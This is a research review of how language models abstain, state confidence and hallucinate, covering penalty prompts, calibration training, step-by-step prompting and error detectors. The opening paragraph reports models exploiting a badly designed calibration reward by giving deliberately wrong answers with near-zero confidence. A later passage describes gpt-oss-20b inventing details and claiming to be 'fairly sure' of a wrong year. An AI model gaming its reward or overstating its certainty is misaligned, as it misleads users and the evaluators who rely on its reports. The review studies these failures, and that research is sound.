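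Developers can train models to give better confidence estimates, which would make the outside threshold more useful. But Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that a badly designed reward can favor wrong answers. This happens, for example, if the reward is −(1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. A model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right averages −0.25 if it gives that answer and reports 50% confidence. It can get almost 0 by giving an answer that is almost certainly wrong and reporting almost no confidence. Adding one point for each correct answer fixes this, because the best answer with 50% confidence then averages 0.25. Tan and colleagues found that models exploit badly designed rewards of this kind on real question sets.

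### Models that respond to the number

Some larger models adjust to a stated threshold. For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. All four abstained more as the threshold rose. However, they still answered too often at 75% and 90% (penalties of 3 and 9), where each would have scored higher by always abstaining.

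One possible reason for the contrast with RiskEval is that these prompts stated both the confidence threshold and the credit for abstaining. RiskEval stated only the penalty, so models had to calculate the threshold, such as 90% confidence for a penalty of 9. But the *Nature* test also used larger models and a different kind of question, and either could explain the difference.

All four models date from 2025. Newer models can abstain when told to, as the low hallucination rates on the autumn 2026 AA-Omniscience leaderboard show. But every model on that leaderboard receives the same instruction, so the results can't show whether a model would become more cautious if the penalty for errors rose.

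Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test with four options. They told models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and give the answer only if the rating was above a stated threshold. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, and large models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but they did not follow it exactly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so the model should have answered every question.

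Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether low confidence causes abstention or only accompanies it. In a version of the experiment without a stated threshold, they steered Gemma 3 with a vector built by contrasting questions it was confident about with questions it was not. Gemma abstained less when they raised the confidence signal and more when they lowered it. This is good evidence that a model can act on its own uncertainty. The result may not hold for every model, because the researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis after it abstained on only 4% of questions.

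### Why plain instructions work better than penalties

Plain instructions to abstain had large effects in Hintsanen's tests and on AbstentionBench, possibly because the reason to abstain was often visible in the prompt, such as a passage that lacked the answer or a question that left out a number. To respond to a penalty for errors, a model has to estimate whether its own memory is reliable.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* provides a check on this explanation because all its questions are closed-book and answerable, so nothing in the prompt suggests that information is missing. Its author, Dongsun Moon, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The table gives average abstention rates. Prompts that stated a confidence threshold set it at 75%.

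| Prompt | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| No scoring rule | 4% |
| Threshold rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording | 20% |
| The same rule expressed as point penalties | 24% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| Threshold rule plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

Permission to abstain without a stated threshold had more than twice the effect of the threshold rule. The questions were the same, so a visible gap in the prompt can't explain the difference. The threshold's value had almost no effect. With the extra line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without that line, it lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a model following the rule would have abstained at least as often at 90% as at 50%.

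Moon then ran a separate test on 50 questions in which the models didn't have to estimate their own confidence. Each model saw its earlier answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and the threshold, and had to choose whether to give the answer. If the stated probability is 70%, for example, the model should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt contained only the numbers, without the question or answer.

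These small models therefore have trouble applying the threshold even when they don't have to estimate their own confidence. The test is imperfect, because two of the four model families also gave considerable weight to their own opinion of the answer. Two larger models did better, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 0.31. But when they had to decide about their own answers, with the extra line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. For these two models, the self-knowledge explanation may be partly right.

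The small models were selective about when they abstained, however. With the extra line, they answered only 7–9% of questions but got more than 80% of those right, compared with 35–61% when they had to answer everything. Wording that offers abstention as a reply seems to make a model cautious, and the model then seems to use its own uncertainty to choose which questions to answer. The stated number has little effect on how cautious it is.

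This caution removes many true answers. At a threshold of 50%, the extra line led the model OLMo 3 to decline 483 of the 500 questions, but it would have answered about 155 of those (32%) correctly. Moon compared the line with an external threshold based on the model's own estimate that its answer was true, corrected using questions with known answers. At 50%, this threshold let through 46% of answers on average across the 12 versions, and 71% of those were correct. The correction needs suitable data, though. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 75%, the result was worse than never answering.

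### Training with a fixed penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues blame training for the failure of their prompts. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model earns a reward for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, and its weights change to make rewarded behaviour more likely. During training, their remedy, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for an error. It goes beyond prompt conditioning because it changes the weights.

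They trained separate versions of Qwen3.5-4B on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, using a different penalty for each version. The first three columns below are percentages of all answers, and the last two are points per 100 questions, calculated from the first three.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
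|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | close to 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.39% | 60 | 35 |

The penalty of 1 is a very good tradeoff, removing about five wrong answers for each correct answer lost. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removes another 3.5 wrong answers per 100 questions but loses about 25 correct ones, or about seven for each error avoided. The higher penalty is worthwhile only if an error does more than seven times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

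Training with too high a penalty for errors can teach a model to abstain on everything, as happened when Mohamadi and colleagues trained a smaller model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20.

Training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model to follow whatever penalty the prompt stated. They chose the penalty for each problem at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. This model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. The researchers suspect that training treated the changing penalties partly as noise.

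### Training one model to follow any target

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) traces an earlier failure of this kind to a detail of the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO samples several responses to each question and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. It then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary.

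Suppose half of the responses to a question are wrong and half are abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are −1 and 0, their average is −0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5. The algorithm gives wrong answers a value of −1 and abstentions +1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are −9 and 0, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the values are again −1 and +1. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and He and colleagues found few such groups.

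Their method, RLEC, skips the division, so a larger penalty has a larger effect. But penalties for targets near 100% are very large and can make training unstable, so RLEC gradually scales down the rewards for high targets during training. For any one target, it scales the rewards for correct answers and errors by the same factor, which leaves the threshold for answering unchanged.

He et al. trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Each prompt stated a target for accuracy among answered questions, from 0% to 90%. They tested the models on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy among answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%.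 The smaller model did respond to the stated target, but at 90% its accuracy fell about nine points short on average.

The results behind this average differ widely between subjects. The next table compares the larger model's average shortfall across ten targets, in percentage points, with that of a version that received ordinary training.

| Benchmark | Accuracy when it must answer | Shortfall, ordinary training | Shortfall, RLEC |
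|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.8% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 27.3% | 22.1 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA | 66.6% | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.1% | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| AA-Omniscience | 20.0% | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 8.3% | 37.2 | 36.8 |

We learn little from GSM8K, because a model that is right about 95% of the time meets every target without abstaining. The AIME result is more impressive because the model can solve only about a quarter of the problems, yet it abstains selectively enough to meet all ten targets. In a finer test on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, He and colleagues raised the target one percentage point at a time, and the number of wrong answers fell much faster than the number of correct ones.

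On SimpleQA Verified, RLEC barely reduced the shortfall. The figure of 36.8 implies that only about 9% of the answers the model chose to give were correct, close to the 8.3% it gets when it must answer everything. It made fewer errors than the ordinary version because it abstained more, but it chose which questions to answer hardly better than at random. He et al. note that errors on such questions more often come from missing knowledge, which leaves fewer questions the model could get right. But a missing fact is also the clearest reason to abstain, and the model apparently could not tell which facts it lacked.

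The training data may be part of the reason. HotpotQA normally supplies the passages needed for an answer. Tan and colleagues modify it by removing two of the sources at random, so some questions lack relevant evidence. If He and colleagues use a similar version, their models mostly learned to abstain when a calculation was doubtful or a passage was missing, and were trained much less to judge whether they remembered a fact.

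## Do step-by-step prompts prevent errors or make them harder to detect?

Answering a question in steps may expose gaps in a model's knowledge that the model cannot identify itself. Developers usually use step-by-step prompts to raise accuracy. This often works with smaller models, but supplying the steps brought little or no gain with the leading models of 2025. Written reasoning can make a model more confident in its wrong answers, which makes detectors that rely on its confidence less effective. Comparing several answers to the same question still catches many of these errors.

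### One question, three prompts

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of asking a question that depends on several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city.

- A direct prompt asks the question as it stands, and the model gives only its answer.
- An assistive prompt adds a list of smaller questions: which countries were the founding members, what is the capital of each, and which of those cities is the northernmost? The model answers all three in one reply.
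- An incremental prompt asks the smaller questions one at a time, in separate calls. The software inserts each answer into the next question, so the second call might ask for the capitals of Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. During these calls the model sees neither the original question nor the earlier steps. A final call turns the chain of answers into one reply.

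The last step is harder than it looks, because Berlin is only slightly north of Amsterdam. If a model answers "the Netherlands" to the direct prompt, the mistake could be in any of the three steps, and the other two prompts show which one.

Madhwal and colleagues tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six datasets. They checked every list of smaller questions by hand, so wrong answers should not be due to a bad list. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the nine models, graded the replies. They told the models in the prompts to answer even when unsure, so higher accuracy here means fewer wrong answers.

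### Large gains for smaller models only

The table shows each model's average accuracy with the direct prompt, and the change in percentage points with each of the other two prompts. The averages weight all datasets equally.

| Model | Direct | Assistive | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | +9.9 | +7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | +10.7 | +14.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 22% | +10.1 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24% | +11.9 | +9.3 |
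| Qwen2.5 72B | 32% | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

The six smaller models improved a lot on average, but unevenly. The assistive prompt raised Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy from 31.7% to 58.5% on the Bamboogle questions, but by only 1.2 points on HotpotQA.

The assistive prompt also contained a few solved examples, which the direct prompt lacked, so the steps may not explain all of the improvement. The incremental prompts had no such examples and still helped, which suggests that the steps explain much of it. But the models didn't have to plan those steps. A user who has only a small model would need to get the plan from somewhere else, and the model's own plan might help less.

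Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the three strongest models no longer need the plan because they have learned to break questions down themselves. A simpler explanation for GPT-5.1 is that it ran with medium reasoning effort, so it could work through the steps before giving its "direct" answer. For GPT-5.1, the experiment compares the model's own plan with someone else's. The incremental prompt may do worse because a smaller question can be ambiguous when asked without the original one.

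The flat averages for the strongest models hide changes in both directions. When GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different answers to the direct and assistive prompts, both answers were wrong about 67% of the time. The remaining third split almost evenly between errors that the assistive prompt corrected and correct answers that it made wrong. Asked when work began on the world's second-longest road tunnel, GPT-5.1 answered 2002 with the direct prompt. With the assistive prompt, it first named the Yamate Tunnel and then gave the correct year, 1992. Asked for the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named the Wilshire Grand Center with the direct prompt, but switched to the Salesforce Tower when it worked through the steps.

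The tunnel answer looks like an error about a fact the model already held. When both prompts produce wrong answers, the model is more likely to lack the fact.

### More reasoning can mean more guesses

Many questions of fact have no useful intermediate steps. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models closed-book questions and varied how long each model reasoned. For most models they changed a setting for effort or length, and for the rest they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. They also let most models answer "I don't know".

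More reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy. Wrong answers became more common for GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and rarer for Grok-3 mini and a distilled DeepSeek model. Zhao and colleagues found that on SimpleQA, 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors came from questions on which it had previously abstained. Of the questions Grok-3 mini stopped getting wrong, it abstained on 93.1% and answered 6.9% correctly. Reasoning length mostly affected how often these models answered.

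One transcript shows how a guess can become a firm claim. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b listed a few possible dates for an award and then abstained. At high effort, it wrote "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, wrote that it was "fairly sure", and gave the wrong year as its answer.

These results compare shorter with longer reasoning, so they don't show that reasoning is useless for factual questions. Zhao and colleagues note that turning reasoning on can still help a model that otherwise answers immediately.

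### Abstaining when two answers disagree

Even if the smaller questions don't improve a model's answers, they can help identify doubtful ones. Madhwal and colleagues propose disagreement-based abstention. The software asks a question directly and again in steps, and a model judge compares the two final answers. If they mean the same thing, the user receives the direct answer, and otherwise "I don't know".

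The researchers compare this rule with two methods that need less compute. In the first, they tell the model it may say "I don't know" and give it 15 examples chosen to match its own successes and failures. In the second, they ask the model "Are you sure?" after it answers, and withhold the answer if the model says no.

The measures score each method as an error detector. Precision is the share of withheld answers that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the method withheld. F1 combines the two. Because each method gives only a yes or no, AUROC is the average of recall and the share of right answers that the method let through.

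GPT-5.1 answered 104 of the 123 Bamboogle questions correctly with the direct prompt and 19 wrongly. The published rates imply the following counts:

| Method | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission, with examples | 6 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| "Are you sure?" | 7 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Disagreement, incremental | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
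| Disagreement, assistive | 12 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

With the assistive prompt, withholding answers when there was disagreement cut the error rate among answered questions from 15.4% to 6.4%. About 12 of the 14 withheld answers were wrong, compared with about two if 14 had been withheld at random.

The rule had one of its best results for GPT-5.1 on Bamboogle. On the harder MuSiQue questions, the rule detected wrong answers with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.59. It withheld about 77 of 130 wrong answers and about 26 of 152 right ones, and roughly 30% of the answers it let through were wrong.

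The next table gives F1 and AUROC averaged over all six datasets. Its first row, calculated from the models' accuracy, shows the result of withholding every answer.

| Method | GPT-5.1 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 0.42 / 0.50 | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.91 / 0.50 |
| Permission, with examples | 0.41 / 0.63 | 0.49 / 0.62 | 0.57 / 0.60 |
| "Are you sure?" | 0.49 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.68 |
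| Disagreement, assistive | 0.61 / 0.73 | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.75 |

A program that never answered would match Qwen3-8B's F1 of 0.90, because most of the model's direct answers are wrong. AUROC is the better measure here. For all three models, disagreement has a higher average AUROC than the two methods that need less compute.

A third alternative is self-consistency, one of the three signals in Hintsanen's gate. Madhwal and colleagues sampled seven direct answers and abstained unless at least four agreed. With GPT-5.1, this caught only 5–18% of errors across four datasets, but four out of seven is a lenient threshold. When they instead used the number of matching answers as a score, its average AUROC over three datasets was 0.65 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.81 for disagreement. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, self-consistency scored slightly higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.73. A score with seven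 levels has some advantage over a yes-or-no signal, but there is still little evidence that decomposition beats simple repetition in the strongest models.

The assistive version of the disagreement check also uses 5.64 times as many tokens as a direct answer, compared with 1.26 times for "Are you sure?" and 6.51 times for self-consistency. It needs a good list of smaller questions. The researchers reviewed Qwen2.5 72B's lists for 120 questions by hand and found 103 valid, so larger models can probably write their own.

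### Errors that both prompts repeat

The rule cannot catch an error that the model repeats under both prompts. On CRAG, another of the six datasets, GPT-5.1 repeated about 60% of its errors, and "Are you sure?" had a higher F1 than the rule, 0.66 against 0.53. Withholding an answer when either method flagged it raised F1 to 0.75. This combination also raised GPT-5.1's average AUROC over the six datasets from 0.73 to 0.76, but it lowered the averages for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-8B because it withheld more correct answers.

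Agreement can also look more informative than it is. Madhwal and colleagues report that GPT-5.1's correct answers on Mintaka, a set of relatively easy questions, were 42 times as likely to agree as not to agree. But 93.6% of all its answers to those questions agreed, so the ratio would have been about 15 even if agreement had nothing to do with correctness.

Another drawback for smaller models is that the rule withholds the answer whenever the steps correct a wrong one, because the two answers then differ. With Qwen2.5 72B on Bamboogle, it withholds correct answers to at least a quarter of the questions. A user of that model would often do better to use the assistive prompt's answer.

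### Higher accuracy, weaker warning signs

Checking for disagreement requires a second set of answers. Many detectors instead try to judge an answer from the model's confidence in it, and step-by-step prompts can interfere with that. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) first tested this with multiple-choice questions, treating a low probability for the chosen option as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

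On ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 science questions, a step-by-step prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 90.50% to 97.67%, but the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from its token probabilities fell from 85.98 to 77.39 on a scale of 0 to 100. By this measure, a random wrong answer looked more suspect than a random right one 77% of the time, down from 86%.

The prompt was still clearly worth using, because it cut the number of wrong answers from about 111 to about 27. A detector applied to the direct answers would have to catch 84 of the 111 errors to match that, and it would probably also reject many right answers.

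With so few errors left, the second AUROC is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way, so the fall on this dataset alone could be chance. But Cheng, Su and colleagues also tested a distilled DeepSeek model, two other step-by-step prompts and two other sets of questions, and AUROC fell in all 18 comparisons for the two models, which is more convincing. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, Llama's AUROC fell from 79.97 to 76.07 with the basic step-by-step prompt.

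Their main experiments covered longer answers to factual questions and summaries of news articles. They used four open models, three step-by-step prompts and eight detectors, and checked each combination for a drop in AUROC. The next table counts the results by detector.

| What the detector uses | Detector | Settings in which AUROC fell |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated certainty | Verbalized Certainty | 42 of 54 |
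| The model's own check against other sampled answers | SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | 68 of 96 |
| Internal activity for each token | In-Context Sharpness | 68 of 96 |
| Token probabilities | Perplexity | 64 of 96 |
| Contradictions between sampled answers | SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 56 of 96 |
| Internal representations of the answer | Hidden Score | 53 of 96 |
| Differences in meaning between sampled answers | EigenScore | 48 of 96 |
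| Attention to different parts of the text | Attention Score | 41 of 96 |

Cheng, Su and colleagues report declines in 440 of 768 settings, or 57%. Their tables cover only 726 settings, because they omit stated certainty for one model and for the summaries, so the share is closer to 61%. If the prompts had no effect, about half of the settings would show a decline by chance, so the overall effect is modest. The effect is large for detectors that ask the model to judge its own work.

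The researchers conclude that detectors based on repeated sampling are more robust than those based on internal states. EigenScore fits that conclusion, but Attention Score, the least affected detector, uses internal states.

A model can state high certainty in a wrong answer. When a TriviaQA question asked for Walter Matthau's first film, a model answered incorrectly but added that it relied on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia. Its stated certainty could then rise from 0.2 to 1.0. When the software sampled more answers, the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in only 3 of 15 in one test and 1 of 20 in another, which was enough to show some disagreement.

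The labels in these experiments are also imperfect. On questions from the HaluEval dataset, the step-by-step prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 6 points when the software graded answers by matching words, but by 37 points when it compared meanings. The prompt evidently changed how the software labelled answers, which could have changed AUROC as well.

### Hidden errors, or only the hard ones left?

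AUROC can fall because a step-by-step prompt corrects the errors that were easy to detect, so a fall doesn't prove that reasoning hides errors. Suppose a direct prompt produces 100 wrong answers. A detector has a 95% chance of scoring each of 70 easy cases as more suspect than a random right answer, and a 60% chance for each of the 30 hard ones. The overall AUROC is the average, 0.845. Now suppose a step-by-step prompt corrects 60 of the easy cases and changes nothing else. The remaining 10 easy and 30 hard cases give an AUROC of about 0.69, although no error has become harder to detect.

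Separating the two explanations requires comparing the same errors under both prompts. Cheng, Su and colleagues offer partial evidence by plotting token probabilities for wrong answers, which move towards certainty when the model reasons first. This suggests that step-by-step prompts make some errors harder to detect. But the researchers do not calculate AUROC on a matched set of questions, so their results can't show how much of the fall in AUROC comes from each cause.

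In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) make a matched comparison, though of calibration instead of detection. They gave seven models MMLU questions with and without a step-by-step prompt, then kept only the questions on which a model chose the same option both times, so the step-by-step prompt could not have removed any errors. The gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy still grew for all seven, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

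Reasoning can inflate confidence even when it doesn't change the answer, but that doesn't show whether errors become harder to find. If a prompt raised every probability but still ranked the answers in the same order, calibration would get worse and AUROC would stay the same.

The best evidence on detection comes from models that answer questions about images. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) had Qwen3-VL-8B reason about questions from the OK-VQA dataset and selected 3,900 cases in which the final answer appeared in the reasoning. They masked every mention of that answer there and recalculated the probability of the same final answer. Their detection score is 1 if discarding the least confident answers removes all the wrong ones first, and 0 if it does no better than discarding answers at random.

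| Condition | Accuracy | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 59.7% | 0.498 |
| Reasoning | 57.7% | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 57.7% | 0.475 |
| Reasoning with random words masked | 57.7% | 0.210 |

The last three rows contain exactly the same answers, so a different mix of errors can't explain why masking restored most of the lost detection. The reasoning text had made errors harder for this detector to find. Once a model has written "the answer is 3 inches", the token "3" becomes very likely whether or not it is right, so its probability is no longer much help in judging whether it correctly answers the original question.

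Welch and colleagues found a similar effect in a case where reasoning made a model less accurate. When the same model identified cat and dog breeds, reasoning lowered its accuracy from 79.3% to 76.2% and the detection score from 0.710 to 0.231. A net removal of easy errors can't explain that drop in detection.

Step-by-step prompts therefore do make some errors harder to detect, at least from token probabilities in these image models. For closed-book text questions, none of these three studies reports AUROC on the same errors under both prompts, so the size of the effect is unknown. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a similar gap in the evidence on accuracy. The 58 sources it reviewed on the question included no matched comparison in which a method improved reasoning but made a model less reliable on facts.

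### Detectors that still work

Reasoning can weaken one warning sign of errors while strengthening another, disagreement between repeated answers. Welch and colleagues also sampled ten answers per question and measured how often the answers agreed. Reasoning made agreement a better guide to errors on three of their four datasets. On a set of visual mathematics problems, the detection score rose from 0.345 to 0.684. An error that looks certain in one chain of reasoning may not appear in the next, which is also why comparing direct and step-by-step answers can help detect errors.

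The reasoning text may help reveal errors. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that, in image models that reason before answering, uncertainty in the final answer was worse than chance at detecting errors. Uncertainty measured over the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.786, and the length of the reasoning alone had an AUROC of 0.776.

Detectors can also adapt to step-by-step output. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) study small groups of neurons whose activity predicts whether a model's answer is wrong. They trained separate detectors for five open models in six subjects, with both direct and step-by-step prompts. Average AUROC was 0.783 with direct prompts and 0.806 with step-by-step ones. Of the 30 pairs of model and subject, detection was better with step-by-step prompts in 18 and worse in six. In the remaining six, the two prompts produced identical output.

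Their science questions come from ARC-Challenge, the dataset on which Llama-3.1-8B's token probabilities became a weaker warning sign. The neuron detector for the same model had almost the same AUROC for direct prompts (0.797) and step-by-step prompts (0.796). A detector trained on step-by-step answers may therefore still work where a fixed measure such as token probability becomes weaker. The evidence is limited, because some test sets contained only a few dozen answers and the errors differed between prompts. The average also combines large changes in opposite directions. For general knowledge, AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.995 for Mistral 7B but fell from 0.805 to 0.698 for Llama.

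Results for stated confidence conflict. It was the worst affected detector in Cheng, Su and colleagues' experiments, but *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models stated their confidence more accurately than comparable ordinary models in 33 of 36 settings. The two studies used different measures, AUROC and calibration. The style of reasoning may also matter. Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to exploring alternatives and going back over earlier steps, and ordinary models improved similarly when shown examples of such reasoning. A prompt that leads a model straight to one conclusion gives it less chance to find a reason for doubt.

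*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that models that check for hallucinations are more accurate overall when they reason first, but also assign near-certainty to their wrong verdicts. If a developer can tolerate only a few false alarms, a reasoning detector catches fewer errors than one that answers without reasoning first. Instructing the reasoning detector to require more certainty before flagging an error recovered only part of this loss.

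## Do longer answers become more accurate, or only shorter and vaguer?

In an answer of several sentences, a new prompt can lead a model to correct one claim, drop another and make a third vaguer. In early tests, prompts that made a model check its own draft eliminated more false claims than true ones, mostly by deleting claims rather than changing them. Asking for a short answer is cruder and can make a model more likely to accept a false premise.

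### One biography under two prompts

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) includes a cautious biography prompt that tells the model to state only facts it is confident about, to "omit details you are uncertain about", and not to pad with guesses. The table shows how such a prompt might change a biography of Clara Venn, a person invented for this illustration.

| Plain prompt | True? | Cautious prompt | True? | Change |
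|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist | Yes | She was a chemist | Yes | Kept |
| Born in Leeds | Yes | Born in England | Yes | Made vaguer |
| Born in 1921 | No (1924) | Born in the 1920s | Yes | Made vaguer |
| Studied in Manchester | Yes | – | – | True claim lost |
| Patented a blue dye in 1953 | Yes | Patented a blue dye in 1953 | Yes | Kept |
| Won a national science prize | No | – | – | False claim removed |
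| Died in Hull | No (York) | Died in Hull | No | Error kept |
| – | – | Spent her whole career in industry | No | New error |

Precision rises from four true claims out of seven (57%) to four out of six (67%). The number of true claims stays at four, so a recall measure that counts them would not change. But the cautious prompt does not replace any error with the exact fact, and the reader no longer learns that Venn came from Leeds or studied in Manchester.

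### Checking a draft claim by claim

Chain-of-verification makes a model check its draft before the user sees it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps, which a single model performs without a search engine:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that test the claims in it.
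3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft to fit the new answers.

In one example, a user asks for politicians born in New York City, and the model's draft answer includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When the model answers separate questions about their birthplaces, it correctly gives Chicago and Boston. It then leaves both out of its final list and adds Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who was born in New York.

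The third step works best if the prompt does not include the draft. In the "joint" version, the model writes both the questions and the answers in response to one prompt that includes the draft, and it tends to repeat the draft's errors. The "factored" version puts each question in a separate prompt without the draft. "Factor+revise" adds another prompt for each question, in which the model compares the new answer with the draft and notes any conflict.

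Dhuliawala and colleagues tested all three on biographies with Llama 65B, a 2023 model. The last two columns of the table are estimated by multiplying the average precision (FActScore) by the average number of facts.

| Method | FActScore | Facts per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with solved examples | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
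| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

With factor+revise, the average biography lost 4.3 facts, about 3.8 of them unsupported. Randomly deleting facts to reach the same total of 12.3 would have left only about 6.9 supported facts instead of 8.8, so the model was fairly good at removing the unsupported ones. However, the number of supported facts did not rise, so although the model may have corrected some claims and lost others, the overall effect was to delete facts.

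Shortening alone does not produce such a gain. When the researchers cut the biographies of another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to ten sentences, its FActScore rose only from 41.3% to 42.7%. Precision also does not measure how many supported facts a biography contains. The uncut biographies averaged 64.9 facts, of which about 27 were supported, three times as many as in the verified biographies, and about 38 were unsupported.

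The method lost a larger share of true items when the task was to list people with a certain profession born in a certain city. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 65B gave an average of 0.59 correct names and 2.95 wrong ones. When it wrote the verification questions in one prompt and answered them in another, it gave 0.38 correct and 0.68 wrong. Correct names fell by 36% and wrong names by 77%, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of correct names relatively small.

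Some evidence also suggests real correction. On 418 closed-book questions with several short answers each, the factored version raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46. Deleting answers cannot raise recall, so the model must have given some correct answers that it missed with the ordinary prompt.

### Why separate questions can help

Chain-of-verification depends on a model being able to answer a narrow question about a fact that it gets wrong in a longer text. Dhuliawala and colleagues report that only about 17% of the names in Llama's lists were correct, but that it answered about 70% of the verification questions correctly. These are different tasks, though, and recalling where a given person was born is easier than naming someone born in a given city.

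*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) makes a fairer comparison by asking for the same facts both one at a time and together in a long answer. Almost all the models it tested were more accurate when answering one question at a time. In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily for facts that came later in the request.

Models also seem to learn to recognise a fact before they can produce it, according to *The Future of Facts* (2026). This could help them check their own answers. But the same study found that a model trained on an updated fact may accept both the old and new answers as correct, so a self-check could approve an outdated claim.

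The form of the question matters for a similar reason. Dhuliawala and colleagues got better results from open questions, such as "Where was she born?", than from yes-or-no questions that contained the claim. In their examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim whether or not it was true.

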